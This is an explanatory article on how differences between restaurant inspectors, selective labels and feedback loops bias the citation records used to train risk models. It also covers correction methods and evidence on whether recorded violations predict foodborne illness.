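The purple and blue groups made 24% of the training visits but accounted for about 52% of the positive labels. Sorting inspectors by their citation rates exaggerates the gaps slightly, because a few will land in the top group by chance. But chance cannot explain much of a gap this large, and the purple group's rate was just as high (43%) in the later test data.

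The last column comes from Singh and colleagues' check on whether the purple group simply had worse restaurants. Most establishments had visits from more than one group over the four years, and the rates barely change at these shared establishments. But the purple and brown rates could still come from different restaurants, because purple inspectors might share restaurants mostly with blue ones, and brown with yellow.

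Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the groups two at a time. When a purple and a brown inspector visited the same restaurant one after the other, the purple inspector was much more often the only one to cite a critical violation, whichever of them came first. In the other pairs, too, the inspector from the group with the higher citation rate was more often the only one to cite. Kitchens change between visits, but there is no reason for them to be worse whenever a purple inspector comes, so the gap is mainly due to the inspectors.

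The training data also allow a rough estimate of the inspectors' share of the label's variance. A yes-or-no label has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.121 when *p* is 14.1%. The six groups' rates, weighted by visits, have a variance of 0.0106 around that average, which is about 9% of the total.

Most of the variation in a single yes-or-no result is noise that no model could predict, so 9% is a larger share than it sounds. A group's rate typically differs from the 14% average by about 10 percentage points, which is a very large difference for a model to find. The 9% also excludes any differences between inspectors in the same group.

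### What the model does with the difference

The purple group's coefficient of 1.555 multiplies the odds of a predicted violation by about 4.7. Having both a critical and a serious violation on the restaurant's own last report only doubles the odds. A restaurant with a purple marker and a clean last report therefore ranks above an otherwise identical one with an orange marker and both kinds of violation.

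This is why all 99 restaurants with the purple marker came up early in the simulated schedule. Inspectors cited 43 of them for a critical violation and found none at the other 56. Kannan and colleagues object that owners have no control over which inspector they get, so the inspector should not affect a restaurant's risk score.

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Given the range of citation rates, they think some restaurants that brown inspectors passed probably deserve more scrutiny than many that purple inspectors cited. If so, part of the model's apparent one-week gain comes from moving strict inspectors' visits forward rather than from finding dangerous kitchens sooner.

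### Florida's inspectors and the effect of a new face

Jin and Lee estimated the effects of restaurants and inspectors together, using 426,831 regular inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors, up to March 2010. The restaurant and the date explained 45.7% of the variation in the number of violations, and adding the inspector's identity raised this to 51.4%.

A note to one of their graphs gives 3.4% and 13.1% for what seems to be the same regression. These lower figures probably leave out the average differences between restaurants. Both pairs imply that knowing the inspector explains about a tenth of the variation that the restaurant and the date do not.

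The true share may be higher. Most Florida inspectors make at least 80% of their visits in four postal districts, so a restaurant may have the same strict inspector for years. The regression can then attribute some of the inspector's strictness to the restaurant. Restaurants may also clean up for an inspector they know to be strict, which would hide part of the difference between inspectors. But estimates for individual inspectors are noisy. For critical violations, only 22 inspectors differed from the benchmark inspector by more than chance could explain, compared with 166 for non-critical ones.

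Inspectors also differ in what they look for. Those who cited many critical violations also tended to cite many "risk factors", such as food at the wrong temperature (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation between critical and non-critical violations was weaker (0.44), so a single strictness score per inspector would not capture differences in the kinds of violations they cite.

Inspectors who were new to a restaurant made 27% of the visits and reported an average of 9.4 violations, while returning inspectors reported 7.4. Part of that gap reflects which inspectors and restaurants were involved. After adjusting for both, Jin and Lee found that new inspectors reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than an inspector on a second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had been coming for a long time, which suggests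 that inspectors gradually stop noticing or reporting some problems.

A restaurant's last result had very little effect on which inspector came next, so the department probably didn't produce this pattern by sending new inspectors to bad restaurants. Changes of inspector were more closely linked to retirements and hiring. Experience had a separate effect, with inspectors who had 30 or fewer previous inspections anywhere in the data reporting 18% to 27% more violations. A restaurant's record can therefore get worse because its usual inspector retired, and a model trained on that record will move the restaurant up the list.

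### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

When inspectors visit a kitchen on different dates, their scores may differ because the kitchen changed. The health department for Seattle and King County avoided this problem in a randomised trial that began in 2014, by sending inspectors out in pairs. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports the results. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week inspecting kitchens with a randomly chosen colleague. Both inspectors scored each kitchen independently and then discussed their differences.

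The inspectors disagreed on 60% of the visits. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that they cited major items differently even when they agreed on the food risks, so some of the disagreement was about what to write down rather than what they had seen. A Massachusetts audit cited by Kannan and colleagues also found that inspectors interpreted standard violations differently and gave restaurants inconsistent instructions for correcting them.

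The 60% figure is a share of visits rather than items. Two inspectors can differ on one item and agree on all the others, so it does not measure how often they would disagree on a label like Chicago's. A department that runs its own paired visits should calculate agreement on the label it plans to use.

Raw agreement can be misleading when citations are rare. Suppose two inspectors make 100 joint visits. Both cite a critical violation on 8, neither does on 78, only the first does on 10 and only the second on 4. They agree on 86% of visits, which sounds good. But one cites on 18% of visits and the other on 12%, so they would agree on about 74% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of reliability, corrects for this:

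kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Both inspectors cited only 8 of the 22 kitchens that at least one of them cited.

### Time of day and the previous visit

The same inspector can also be stricter on some visits than on others. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied 12,017 inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared each inspector's visits to the same establishment, so the results could not be explained by some inspectors being stricter than others or some kitchens being dirtier.

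| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each earlier inspection that day | 3.15% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.07% fewer |
| Each extra violation at the place the inspector visited just before | 1.51% more |
| The place visited just before had clearly got worse | 8% more |
| The inspector has been to this establishment before | 11% fewer |

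Ibanez and Toffel attribute the decline during the day to fatigue. They checked whether inspectors left cleaner places for later in the day, and found that places with more violations on their last report were inspected very slightly later. The effect of a bad visit faded over the next three inspections.

The effects of fatigue and the previous visit are small compared with the gap in strictness in Chicago, where the top group of inspectors has a citation rate about 16 times the bottom group's. The fifth visit of the day would produce about 12% fewer violations than the first. These two effects are also less of a problem for a model builder than strictness if they fall on different restaurants each time, because they then average out over several inspections. A lenient inspector who returns to the same restaurant every year affects its whole record.

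### What a low citation rate may mean

Singh and colleagues caution against reading the brown group's 2.5% as a sign of missed hazards, because inspectors can choose how to deal with a problem. If boxes are blocking the hand-washing sink, one inspector might write a citation, while another might have the staff move the boxes, explain why it matters and write nothing. Both have removed the hazard, and the second may have taught the staff more.

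This explanation is plausible because inspectors in King County often agreed on the risks but still cited them differently. But no published data show how much teaching Chicago's brown inspectors did, so we don't know how much of their low rate it explains. Inspectors also leave out violations for less admirable reasons. The economist Makofske found that they under-reported some violations, by 31% to 90% in some cases, when those violations were likely to affect a restaurant's letter grade.

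King County found a similar effect after it began posting ratings in restaurant windows. The county had hired contractors to observe kitchens without giving the owners any report. Ho and Elias report that inspectors began citing fewer critical violations, but that the contractors saw no matching improvement. The inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to cite violations.

An inspector who records few violations may be missing hazards, or may be teaching staff to correct them without writing them down. The difference matters much more for judging the inspector than for training a model, because in both cases the label is negative for a kitchen that had a hazard when the inspector arrived. A department can distinguish the two by asking inspectors to record every problem they find, including those that staff correct on the spot, and by having independent observers check a sample of inspections.

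### What a department can do

Paired visits, a form of peer review, have the best evidence behind them. Ho compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by two halves of King County's staff, one with peer review and one without, and found that peer review raised the number of violations by 17% to 19%. Elias and Ho told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so counts became more consistent as well as higher. Inspectors still differed substantially in how they cited violations. The county has since made peer review standard practice, monthly or every two months.

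Elias (2017) recommends in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* that pairs of inspectors spend a full day together at full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas, and take turns leading. A model builder needs to know when such a program starts, because a 17% rise in violations could otherwise be mistaken for a decline in hygiene.

The evidence for ordinary retraining is weaker. Tennessee had no regular refresher training during the study period. The state later retrained all its inspectors, but Jones and colleagues did not yet know whether this had helped. Florida required at least 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year and 20 hours a year after that, and its inspectors still differed widely. King County's inspectors were also highly trained, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). Training probably works better when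 it covers the items on which inspectors disagree. King County used its paired visits to find these items and wrote standards for them, but the trial did not test the standards separately from the rest of peer review.

A department also has to decide how strict the common standard should be. In a simulation by Jin and Lee, giving every Florida inspector average strictness lowered the number of critical violations per visit from 1.62 to 1.49, while making them all as strict as the strictest raised it to 5.02. Either change would make the label more consistent.

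The evidence for rotation comes from the same simulation, not from a trial. When Jin and Lee simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district, more than 80% of visits went to an inspector new to the restaurant, and reported violations rose by 11% to 18%, depending on the type. The real gain might differ, because restaurants would adapt and new inspectors might lose their effect if restaurants saw them constantly. Inspectors would still differ as much as before, but each restaurant's record would come to include both strict and lenient ones. This is the main advantage for a model, because it makes differences between inspectors easier to separate from differences between restaurants.

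Changing the daily schedule is cheaper. Ibanez and Toffel suggest limiting the number of inspections per day, but advise departments to test this first and weigh the benefits against the extra labour costs. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of their study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the daily schedule effects disappeared and the effects of the previous visit doubled, but no department has tested that estimate.

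All these remedies improve future records. For existing records, the model builder can only adjust the model. Kannan and colleagues recommend removing the inspector groups from it. Singh and colleagues tried this, and the purple group's visits still came up earliest, though by a smaller margin. The training labels still reflected each inspector's strictness, and the model could probably pick up some of it from other inputs, such as those describing the neighbourhood. Keeping the groups during training but setting them to zero when scoring restaurants also left the purple group ahead.

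A third method nearly eliminated the gap between groups. Singh and colleagues kept each group's daily number of visits fixed and used the scores only to reorder visits within the group. A purple inspector's restaurants are then ranked only against others in the purple group. But this schedule finds violations later, on average, than the city's original one.

Analysts can also adjust the label itself, most simply by subtracting the inspector's citation rate. A citation from a purple inspector then counts as 1 − 0.41 = 0.59 and one from a brown inspector as 0.975, while a clean report counts as −0.41 or −0.025 respectively. This makes a citation stronger evidence when it comes from an inspector who rarely gives them. King County's restaurant ratings similarly compare each restaurant with others in the same postal district, where the same inspectors tend to work. Both methods assume that inspectors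 see equally hazardous restaurants on average. If one district has worse kitchens, the adjustment removes that difference along with the difference between inspectors. The department could check the assumption by rotating inspectors or arranging paired visits outside their usual areas.

Adjustment also cannot recover violations that inspectors did not record. The brown group's 1,878 visits in the training data produced only about 45 positive labels. If those inspectors had cited at the citywide average rate, there would have been about 265, but no formula can identify which other restaurants should have been cited.

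## Calculating what label errors do to a ranking

Inspectors miss some hazards and sometimes cite kitchens that have none. These errors always distort a model's probabilities, but they put restaurants in the wrong order mainly when some inspectors make them more often than others.

Let *p* be the true probability that a restaurant has a hazard when the inspector arrives. The detection rate, *s*, is the chance that the inspector cites a hazard that is there, and the false-citation rate, *f*, is the chance of a citation when there is none. (Both *p* and *s* stood for other things in earlier formulas.) Then

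chance of a citation = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

With enough data, a model trained on citations learns this quantity instead of *p*. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equation for any yes-or-no label that stands in for a target outcome.

### When every inspector makes the same errors

If *s* and *f* are the same everywhere and *s* is larger than *f*, the probability of a citation rises linearly with *p*. With *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.05, restaurants with hazard probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 have citation probabilities of 0.115, 0.245 and 0.44. Sorting by citation probability therefore ranks the restaurants in the correct order, even though the citation probabilities differ from the hazard probabilities.

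The errors still make learning slower. Restaurants at 0.10 and 0.30 are now 13 percentage points apart instead of 20, so distinguishing them takes about 2.3 times as many inspections as it would with error-free labels.

The wrong probabilities can also produce the wrong ranking if the department multiplies them by the number of customers. Suppose one restaurant has a 40% chance of a hazard and serves 100 meals a day, and another has a 5% chance and serves 500. The expected number of meals served under a hazard is 40 a day at the first and 25 at the second. Using citation probabilities, the department would calculate 31 and 41, and visit the second one first. This happens because false citations add the same amount to every restaurant's probability, which matters most for the safest restaurants.

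### When inspectors differ

Now suppose that 30% of kitchens have a hazard. A strict inspector detects 90% of hazards and also cites 20% of safe kitchens, which gives a citation rate of 0.41. A lenient inspector detects 8% of hazards and never cites a safe kitchen, which gives a rate of 0.024. Nobody has measured the real error rates, so these are invented to match the highest and lowest citation rates among Chicago's inspector groups.

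| True chance of a hazard | Chance of a citation, strict inspector | Chance of a citation, lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

If the lenient inspector visits a restaurant with a 60% chance of a hazard and the strict inspector visits one with a 10% chance, the first restaurant ranks below the second (0.048 against 0.27). Every restaurant on the strict inspector's list ranks above every restaurant on the lenient inspector's list, regardless of how likely each is to have a hazard.

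The same records also fit other error rates. If 45% of kitchens had a hazard, the strict inspector could detect 91% of them with no false citations, and the lenient one about 5%. The ranking would still be wrong, but the strict inspector would be doing excellent work, not citing too many kitchens. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes the same problem with diagnoses, where biased labels and real differences between patient groups can look identical in the data.

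Smaller differences between inspectors cause fewer ranking errors. If neither inspector makes false citations, and one detects 70% of hazards and the other 50%, two restaurants swap places only if their true probabilities of a hazard differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

### More citations, fewer hazards

A model can get better at predicting citations while getting worse at finding hazards. Suppose the strict inspector covers the north of a city and the lenient one covers the south. Each district has 100 restaurants with modern kitchens, where the chance of a hazard is 0.1, and 100 with old kitchens, where it is 0.6. The department can visit 200 restaurants this month. It compares a model that uses only the age of the kitchen with one that also uses the district.

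| | Age only | Age and district |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited | All the old kitchens | All the northern kitchens |
| Expected citations | 67 | 89 |
| Expected hazards in the places visited | 120 | 70 |

Adding the district to the model raises the number of citations by a third but cuts the number of hazards in the visited kitchens by about 40%. Any test that uses citations as the right answer would favour the model that includes the district.

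The extra hazards in the first column matter to diners only if the southern inspector gets staff to fix them, with or without a citation. If that inspector does not, the department should send a different inspector.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when extra information does this kind of harm. Suppose that, among otherwise similar cases, a feature is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. They prove that leaving the feature out then reduces the squared error on the true outcome, provided the prediction of the model that includes the feature is linear in it. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information helps as usual.

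Differences between inspectors can make a feature correlate with citations in one direction and with actual violations in the other. Suppose a northern and a southern restaurant each have one past citation, but the southern inspector rarely cites anyone. The southern restaurant probably had the worse kitchen, yet a model trained on citations predicts more of them for the northern restaurant.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this effect in data on the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 predictors and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

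They could show this because the data included a measure of health. For 25,918 felony arrests, they had no record of who really reoffended, so they simulated it. Which model did better depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas. A health department with only citation records also lacks a measure of actual harm, so its comparison of models would depend on similar assumptions.

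The "oracle test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues describe in *Ground(less) Truth*, helps find such problems before anyone collects more data. One imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A model that predicted citations perfectly would still put the lenient inspector's worst kitchens near the bottom of the list.

### Records exist only where somebody looked

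An agency has labels only for the places it inspected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person.

Selective labels can reverse a ranking even if inspectors never make a mistake. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants with clean records and inspects them only after a complaint. Fifty draw complaints, and 20 of those have a hazard. Of the other 950, 40 have a hazard. The true hazard rate is 6%, but the rate among inspected restaurants is 40%. The city also inspects every restaurant with a poor record, and 20% of those have a hazard. A model trained on these inspections and given past records but not complaints will predict that restaurants with clean records are twice as likely to have a hazard as those with poor records.

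*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar pattern in predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms. Doctors may order a definitive test for a patient with a normal-looking tracing because something else worries them, so normal tracings can seem riskier in the training data than they are. Medical statisticians call this problem "verification bias" and have long studied it.

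Universal routine inspection, which produced Chicago's training data, reduces the selection problem because every restaurant gets a label, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Some selection remains if the department cannot finish its list, and it gets worse if the department skips the places with low scores. The problem is much bigger for an agency that mainly follows complaints, because its labels come from places that somebody already suspected and depend on which customers or workers are willing to complain.

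Selective labels also make a new model hard to test. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small lender. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right, but there was no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

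An inspection agency can at least calculate the range of possible results. Suppose a new model selects 300 restaurants. Inspectors had already visited 240 of them and cited 72, but had not visited the other 60. The model's success rate is 24% if none of those 60 would have been cited and 44% if all of them would have been. This gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of selected restaurants that were unvisited. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining data from a randomised trial of two human-run systems, since each system reveals some outcomes that the other would have left unknown.

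### When a model shapes its next training set

Once a department follows a model's ranking, the ranking affects which records the model is trained on next. The simplest feedback loop comes from counting citations. Suppose two districts have equally safe kitchens and equally strict inspectors, and 14% of visits end in a citation. If one district gets 80 visits and the other 20, inspectors will issue about 11 citations in the first and 3 in the second. A model trained on these totals would rate the first district almost four times as risky, and the department would send even more inspectors there. Chicago's model avoids this because its label is the result of a single visit.

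A feedback loop can still form with a label of that kind. If the model wrongly ranks a restaurant high, an inspector soon visits and the clean report lowers its score. But a restaurant wrongly ranked low may not be inspected for a long time, and until then nothing corrects the mistake.

In an extreme example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker accepts only one kind of case, and all the accepted cases turn out positive. Each retraining on those cases pushes the model's single coefficient towards the highest value allowed, because the rejected cases never produce outcomes that could lower it.

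Chicago's model has a partial safeguard, since each year without an inspection raises a restaurant's odds by about 10%. But a critical violation at the last inspection raises them by 35% or 53%, depending on which published coefficient is right. A restaurant without such a violation would have to go uninspected three to four years longer than a restaurant with one to reach the same odds. A strict inspector's citation also counts twice, first as a training label and later as an input to the restaurant's next score.

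Choosing some visits at random is the most reliable way to break the feedback loop. Random visits produce labels for restaurants the model ranks low, and a department can compare the results with the model's predictions. However, inspectors then reach some high-ranked restaurants a little later.

### What a correction has to assume

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues divide the work into two steps. A "measurement model" connects the recorded label to the target outcome, and a prediction model then estimates the result. A team can test the prediction model on new data, but it cannot test the measurement model that way because the target outcome is missing from the data. A team that trains on raw citations also has a measurement model, even if nobody wrote it down. That model assumes that *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.

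Their causal account lists five ways a label can mislead, and a restaurant model can suffer from all of them.

| Source of bias | Restaurant example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | An inspector misses a refrigerator that is too warm |
| Intervention effects | An earlier visit removed the hazard, so the next record is clean |
| Selective labels | Nobody inspected the restaurant, so it has no record |
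| Selection bias | Inspectors visited some kinds of restaurant more than others |
| Confounding | A manager sent an inspector because of a rumour that is not in the data |

A correction for one of these problems may leave the others in place or work only if they are absent. For example, attention can change the error rates. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, by Guerdan and colleagues, re-examined the health-care cost data and found that high cost wrongly suggested high need for 64% of low-need patients in the care program, against 37% of those outside it. Cost missed 13% of high-need patients in the program and 39% outside. This is consistent with closer supervision raising costs. Closely watched restaurants may similarly get more thorough inspections, in which case one pair of error rates per inspector is too simple.

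### Estimating the error rates

The most direct correction uses a validated subsample. An independent team examines a random sample of kitchens at the same time as the regular inspectors, with more time and better equipment. The department treats the team's findings as the truth and calculates *s* and *f* for each inspector. Rearranging the formula then gives

*p* = (chance of a citation − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

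In the example above, this calculation turns the strict inspector's 0.27 back into 0.10 and the lenient inspector's 0.048 back into 0.60. It assumes that the independent team is right, that its sample is representative, and that an inspector's error rates are the same for every restaurant and hazard. The last assumption is doubtful because some hazards are much easier to detect than others.

The method is also least precise for lenient inspectors, whose records need the most correction. Suppose the independent team finds 100 hazardous kitchens on the lenient inspector's visits, and the inspector cited eight of them. The true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 4% to 15%. A restaurant with a citation probability of 0.048 could then have a hazard probability anywhere from about 0.3 to 1. Even this imprecise estimate would take more than 300 joint visits for a single inspector if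 30% of kitchens are hazardous.

Another option is to build the error rates into training. A model normally pays a penalty, or "loss", for each wrong prediction. Let *L*₁ be the loss if the kitchen has a hazard and *L*₀ the loss if it does not. Guerdan and colleagues use a correction from earlier research that replaces these with

loss after a citation = [(1 − *f*)*L*₁ − (1 − *s*)*L*₀] / (*s* − *f*)

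loss after a clean report = [*sL*₀ − *fL*₁] / (*s* − *f*)

On average, the new losses equal the losses from true labels. But for the lenient inspector, the loss after a citation becomes 12.5*L*₁ − 11.5*L*₀. A few citations would have a very large influence on the model, and one mistaken citation could do a lot of harm.

Guerdan and colleagues added a second correction, which gives more weight to the kinds of cases that past decisions made rare in the data. They tested the two corrections together on 60,000 simulated cases. The table shows the percentage of cases each model classified correctly. Every model except the one trained on true outcomes learned from faulty labels.

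| False positives / missed positives | No label correction | Corrected, error rates estimated | Corrected, error rates known | Trained on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 40% | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| 10% / 30% | 68.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| 20% / 20% | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% / 10% | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| 40% / 0% | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

The correction worked well in all five cases when the error rates were known, but it did worse than no correction in two of them when the rates were estimated.

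The estimates in this test came from "anchors", which are cases whose true probability somebody claims to know. If one type of establishment never has a hazard, its citation rate equals *f*. If another type always has one, its citation rate equals *s*. A known average hazard rate can replace either anchor. These methods need no validated sample, but they depend on the claimed probabilities being right. In data from a health-insurance lottery in Oregon, even the highest-risk people had an estimated probability of the outcome of only about 0.85, so corrections that assumed somebody was certain to have it did poorly. It seems just as unlikely that any type of restaurant always has a hazard.

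### Checking a proxy before adjusting it

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents software from Meta that checks a proxy before correcting it. The software tests whether the validated sample represents the whole population, whether the proxy tracks the true outcome case by case, whether the two give the same overall estimate, and whether their relationship holds in new settings. For a restaurant model, a new setting could be another city or a new food code.

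Each failure needs a different remedy. If the sample contains too few bakeries, the analyst can give each one more weight, and if the scores are too high everywhere, the analyst can rescale them. Rescaling all scores with one rising curve corrects the probabilities but keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot undo the ranking reversal described above. A separate curve for each inspector could undo it, but only with enough validated visits for each inspector.

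Darmon and colleagues warn that a proxy that ranks cases badly needs to be replaced or retrained. They also prove that a popular statistical correction increases the average error when the proxy is already good enough. The checks led Meta to reject every candidate proxy in two of six applications. The applications involved problems such as measuring scams and long-term advertising results, so the software has not yet been shown to work on inspection records.

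*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases with no true labels. It needs a second measure that responds to the true outcome but is unaffected by the bias in the records. The paper's real-world case is disaster damage, which US counties report with varying care, and it uses sensor data as the second measure. The method estimates the underlying severity from the sensor data, then compares reported losses across places with similar severity to estimate how much reporting bias raises or lowers the figures.

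Automatic temperature loggers in restaurant refrigerators could serve the same purpose. If two inspectors visit refrigerators with similar logs and one issues citations far more often, the difference probably comes from the inspectors. The loggers would not measure hand-washing or pests, though, and the comparison would mislead if restaurants installed them only where a strict inspector worked. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also assume in their simulations that the bias has a constant size and a known direction, but they assume neither for the real disaster data.

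### Working with ranges

Missing visits need a different correction from faulty labels. If inspectors visited every diner but only a quarter of bakeries, an analyst can count each visited bakery four times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that exact answers require two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if a manager chooses restaurants based on unrecorded rumours, and the second if inspectors never visit some kind of restaurant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew.

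When the assumptions are too doubtful to rely on, a department can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change a decision. Suppose restaurant A has a citation probability of 0.30 and restaurant B, which has a different inspector, has 0.20. If neither inspector makes false citations, A is more hazardous unless its inspector detects more than 1.5 times the share of hazards that B's does. Chicago's orange group cites about 1.4 times as often as its green group, so A would probably still rank as more hazardous if its inspector were in the orange group and B's were in the green. The purple group cites about 16 times as often as the brown group, so a comparison between those groups would not show which restaurant is more hazardous.

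Such ranges show the uncertainty but are often too wide to produce a complete ranking, and they can still be wrong if the department underestimates how much its inspectors differ. More data can narrow them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates how much each additional outcome would reduce uncertainty about the worst losses, and ranks the possible additions by value for money. A health department could similarly set aside some visits for restaurants where the records are least informative and a missed hazard would do the most harm, even if their scores are low.

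## Testing recorded violations against illness

Even a perfect correction for inspectors' errors would show only which kitchens had a violation. To find out whether violations make people ill, researchers need data on illness. They have used such data to study whether restaurants with worse records cause more illness and whether illness falls when records improve.

If restaurants with worse records cause more illness, a department can use the records to decide where to send inspectors. To claim that correcting violations protects diners, the department also needs evidence that illness falls when records improve, which is much harder to get.

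### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a drug. Waiting to see which patients die can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this measure a surrogate if evidence shows that changing it predicts a change in the outcome they care about.

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die. In a large randomised trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

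In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate, which amount to four conditions. In the restaurant version below, the treatment is a program such as posting letter grades in windows, and the surrogate is the inspection record.

| Condition | Restaurant version |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Inspectors record fewer violations after the program starts |
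| The treatment changes the outcome | Fewer diners fall ill |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Restaurants with more violations make more diners ill |
| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | Among restaurants with the same record, those in the program cause as much illness as those outside it |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In symbols, it is

P(illness | record, program) = P(illness | record)

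It fails if owners fix what inspectors check and neglect everything else, or if inspectors start writing less down.

An invented example shows how a record can predict illness and still fail as a surrogate. A city has 1,000 restaurants. The 400 with poor records cause outbreaks at a rate of 3 a year per 1,000 restaurants, and the 600 with good records cause them at a rate of 1. A new program then moves 200 restaurants from poor records to good ones.

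| | Before | After, if kitchens become safer | After, if only the records improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants with poor records | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Outbreaks per 1,000 restaurants with poor records | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outbreaks per 1,000 restaurants with good records | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected outbreaks in the city per year | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the last column, restaurants with poor records still cause outbreaks at twice the rate of the others. Anyone comparing restaurants would find a clear link between records and illness, even though the program prevented no illness.

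Food-safety researchers often assume that recorded violations are a good stand-in for illness. Appling, Lee and Hedberg (2018), in *Risk Factor Violations Associated With Sporadic Salmonella Cases*, write that reductions in risk factors should come with reductions in illness. They call the reduction in illness the ultimate test of regulation, but their study compares restaurants and does not track whether illness falls as inspection records improve.

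### Do restaurants with worse records cause more illness?

The best-known positive result comes from Seattle and King County. In *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (1989), Irwin, Ballard and colleagues started with the 28 restaurants that had a reported outbreak between January 1986 and March 1987. They matched each one to two restaurants in the same health district that had no outbreak and had a routine inspection at about the same date. They then compared the last routine inspection before each outbreak with the matched inspections.

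The outbreak restaurants had scored an average of 83.8 out of 100, and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those with temperature-control violations were ten times as likely.

Using inspections from before the outbreak was sensible, because an inspector who knows that customers fell ill will probably look harder. Matching by district also removes some of the differences between inspectors. But 28 outbreaks are too few to estimate a ratio of five or ten precisely. The matching also didn't account for restaurant size. A large restaurant with a long menu has more chances to break a rule and more customers who could fall ill, so size alone could produce part of the link between violations and illness.

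T. H. Hatfield objected in *Restaurant inspections may not predict foodborne illness*, a letter to the same journal, and published another letter, *Risk factors and non-differential misclassification*, in 1990. Non-differential misclassification means errors equally common in the groups being compared, as when inspectors miss violations equally often in outbreak restaurants and others. Such errors usually make a real link look weaker, so they would not explain away a positive result. Errors more common in one group can make a link appear where none exists.

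Later studies were less encouraging. Cruz, Katz and Suarez (2001) found that overall inspection results in Miami-Dade County, Florida, did not predict outbreaks. In Tennessee, Jones and colleagues looked up 49 restaurants that had caused outbreaks between 1999 and 2002. Scores from their last routine inspections before the outbreaks averaged 81.2, compared with 82.2 for all routine inspections in the study, a difference that chance could easily explain.

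The Tennessee comparison probably understates the gap. The average of 82.2 covers 1993 to 2000, when scores rose from 80.2 to 83.8. Since the outbreaks came at the end of that period or later, 83.8 is a fairer benchmark, which makes the gap 2.6 points instead of 1. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure Jones and colleagues do not report, the margin of error for 49 restaurants is about 2.8 points either way. The true gap could then be between zero and about five points, still less than the seven points in Seattle, though the two places used different forms.

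Even if poor records were strongly linked to outbreaks, most restaurants with poor records would not have one. Tennessee had about 13,000 restaurants and 49 outbreaks in four years, or roughly one outbreak a year per 1,000 restaurants. If a fifth of restaurants had poor scores and were five times as likely to have an outbreak, as in Seattle, about 1 in 380 of them would have a reported outbreak in a given year. That fifth would still account for 56% of outbreaks, so the scores would help in deciding where to inspect first.

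### Why finding no link proves little

Jones and colleagues explain that reported outbreaks are rare compared with the number of restaurants, and that investigators trace only a small percentage of suspected cases to a particular restaurant. Both problems make it easy to miss a real link between violations and illness.

The main limitation is the small number of known outbreaks. Suppose inspectors normally cite a certain violation on 10% of visits, but on 18% of visits to restaurants that later have an outbreak. The 49 outbreak restaurants would then have about nine citations, compared with about five at the normal rate. A standard statistical test would miss a difference of that size about half the time.

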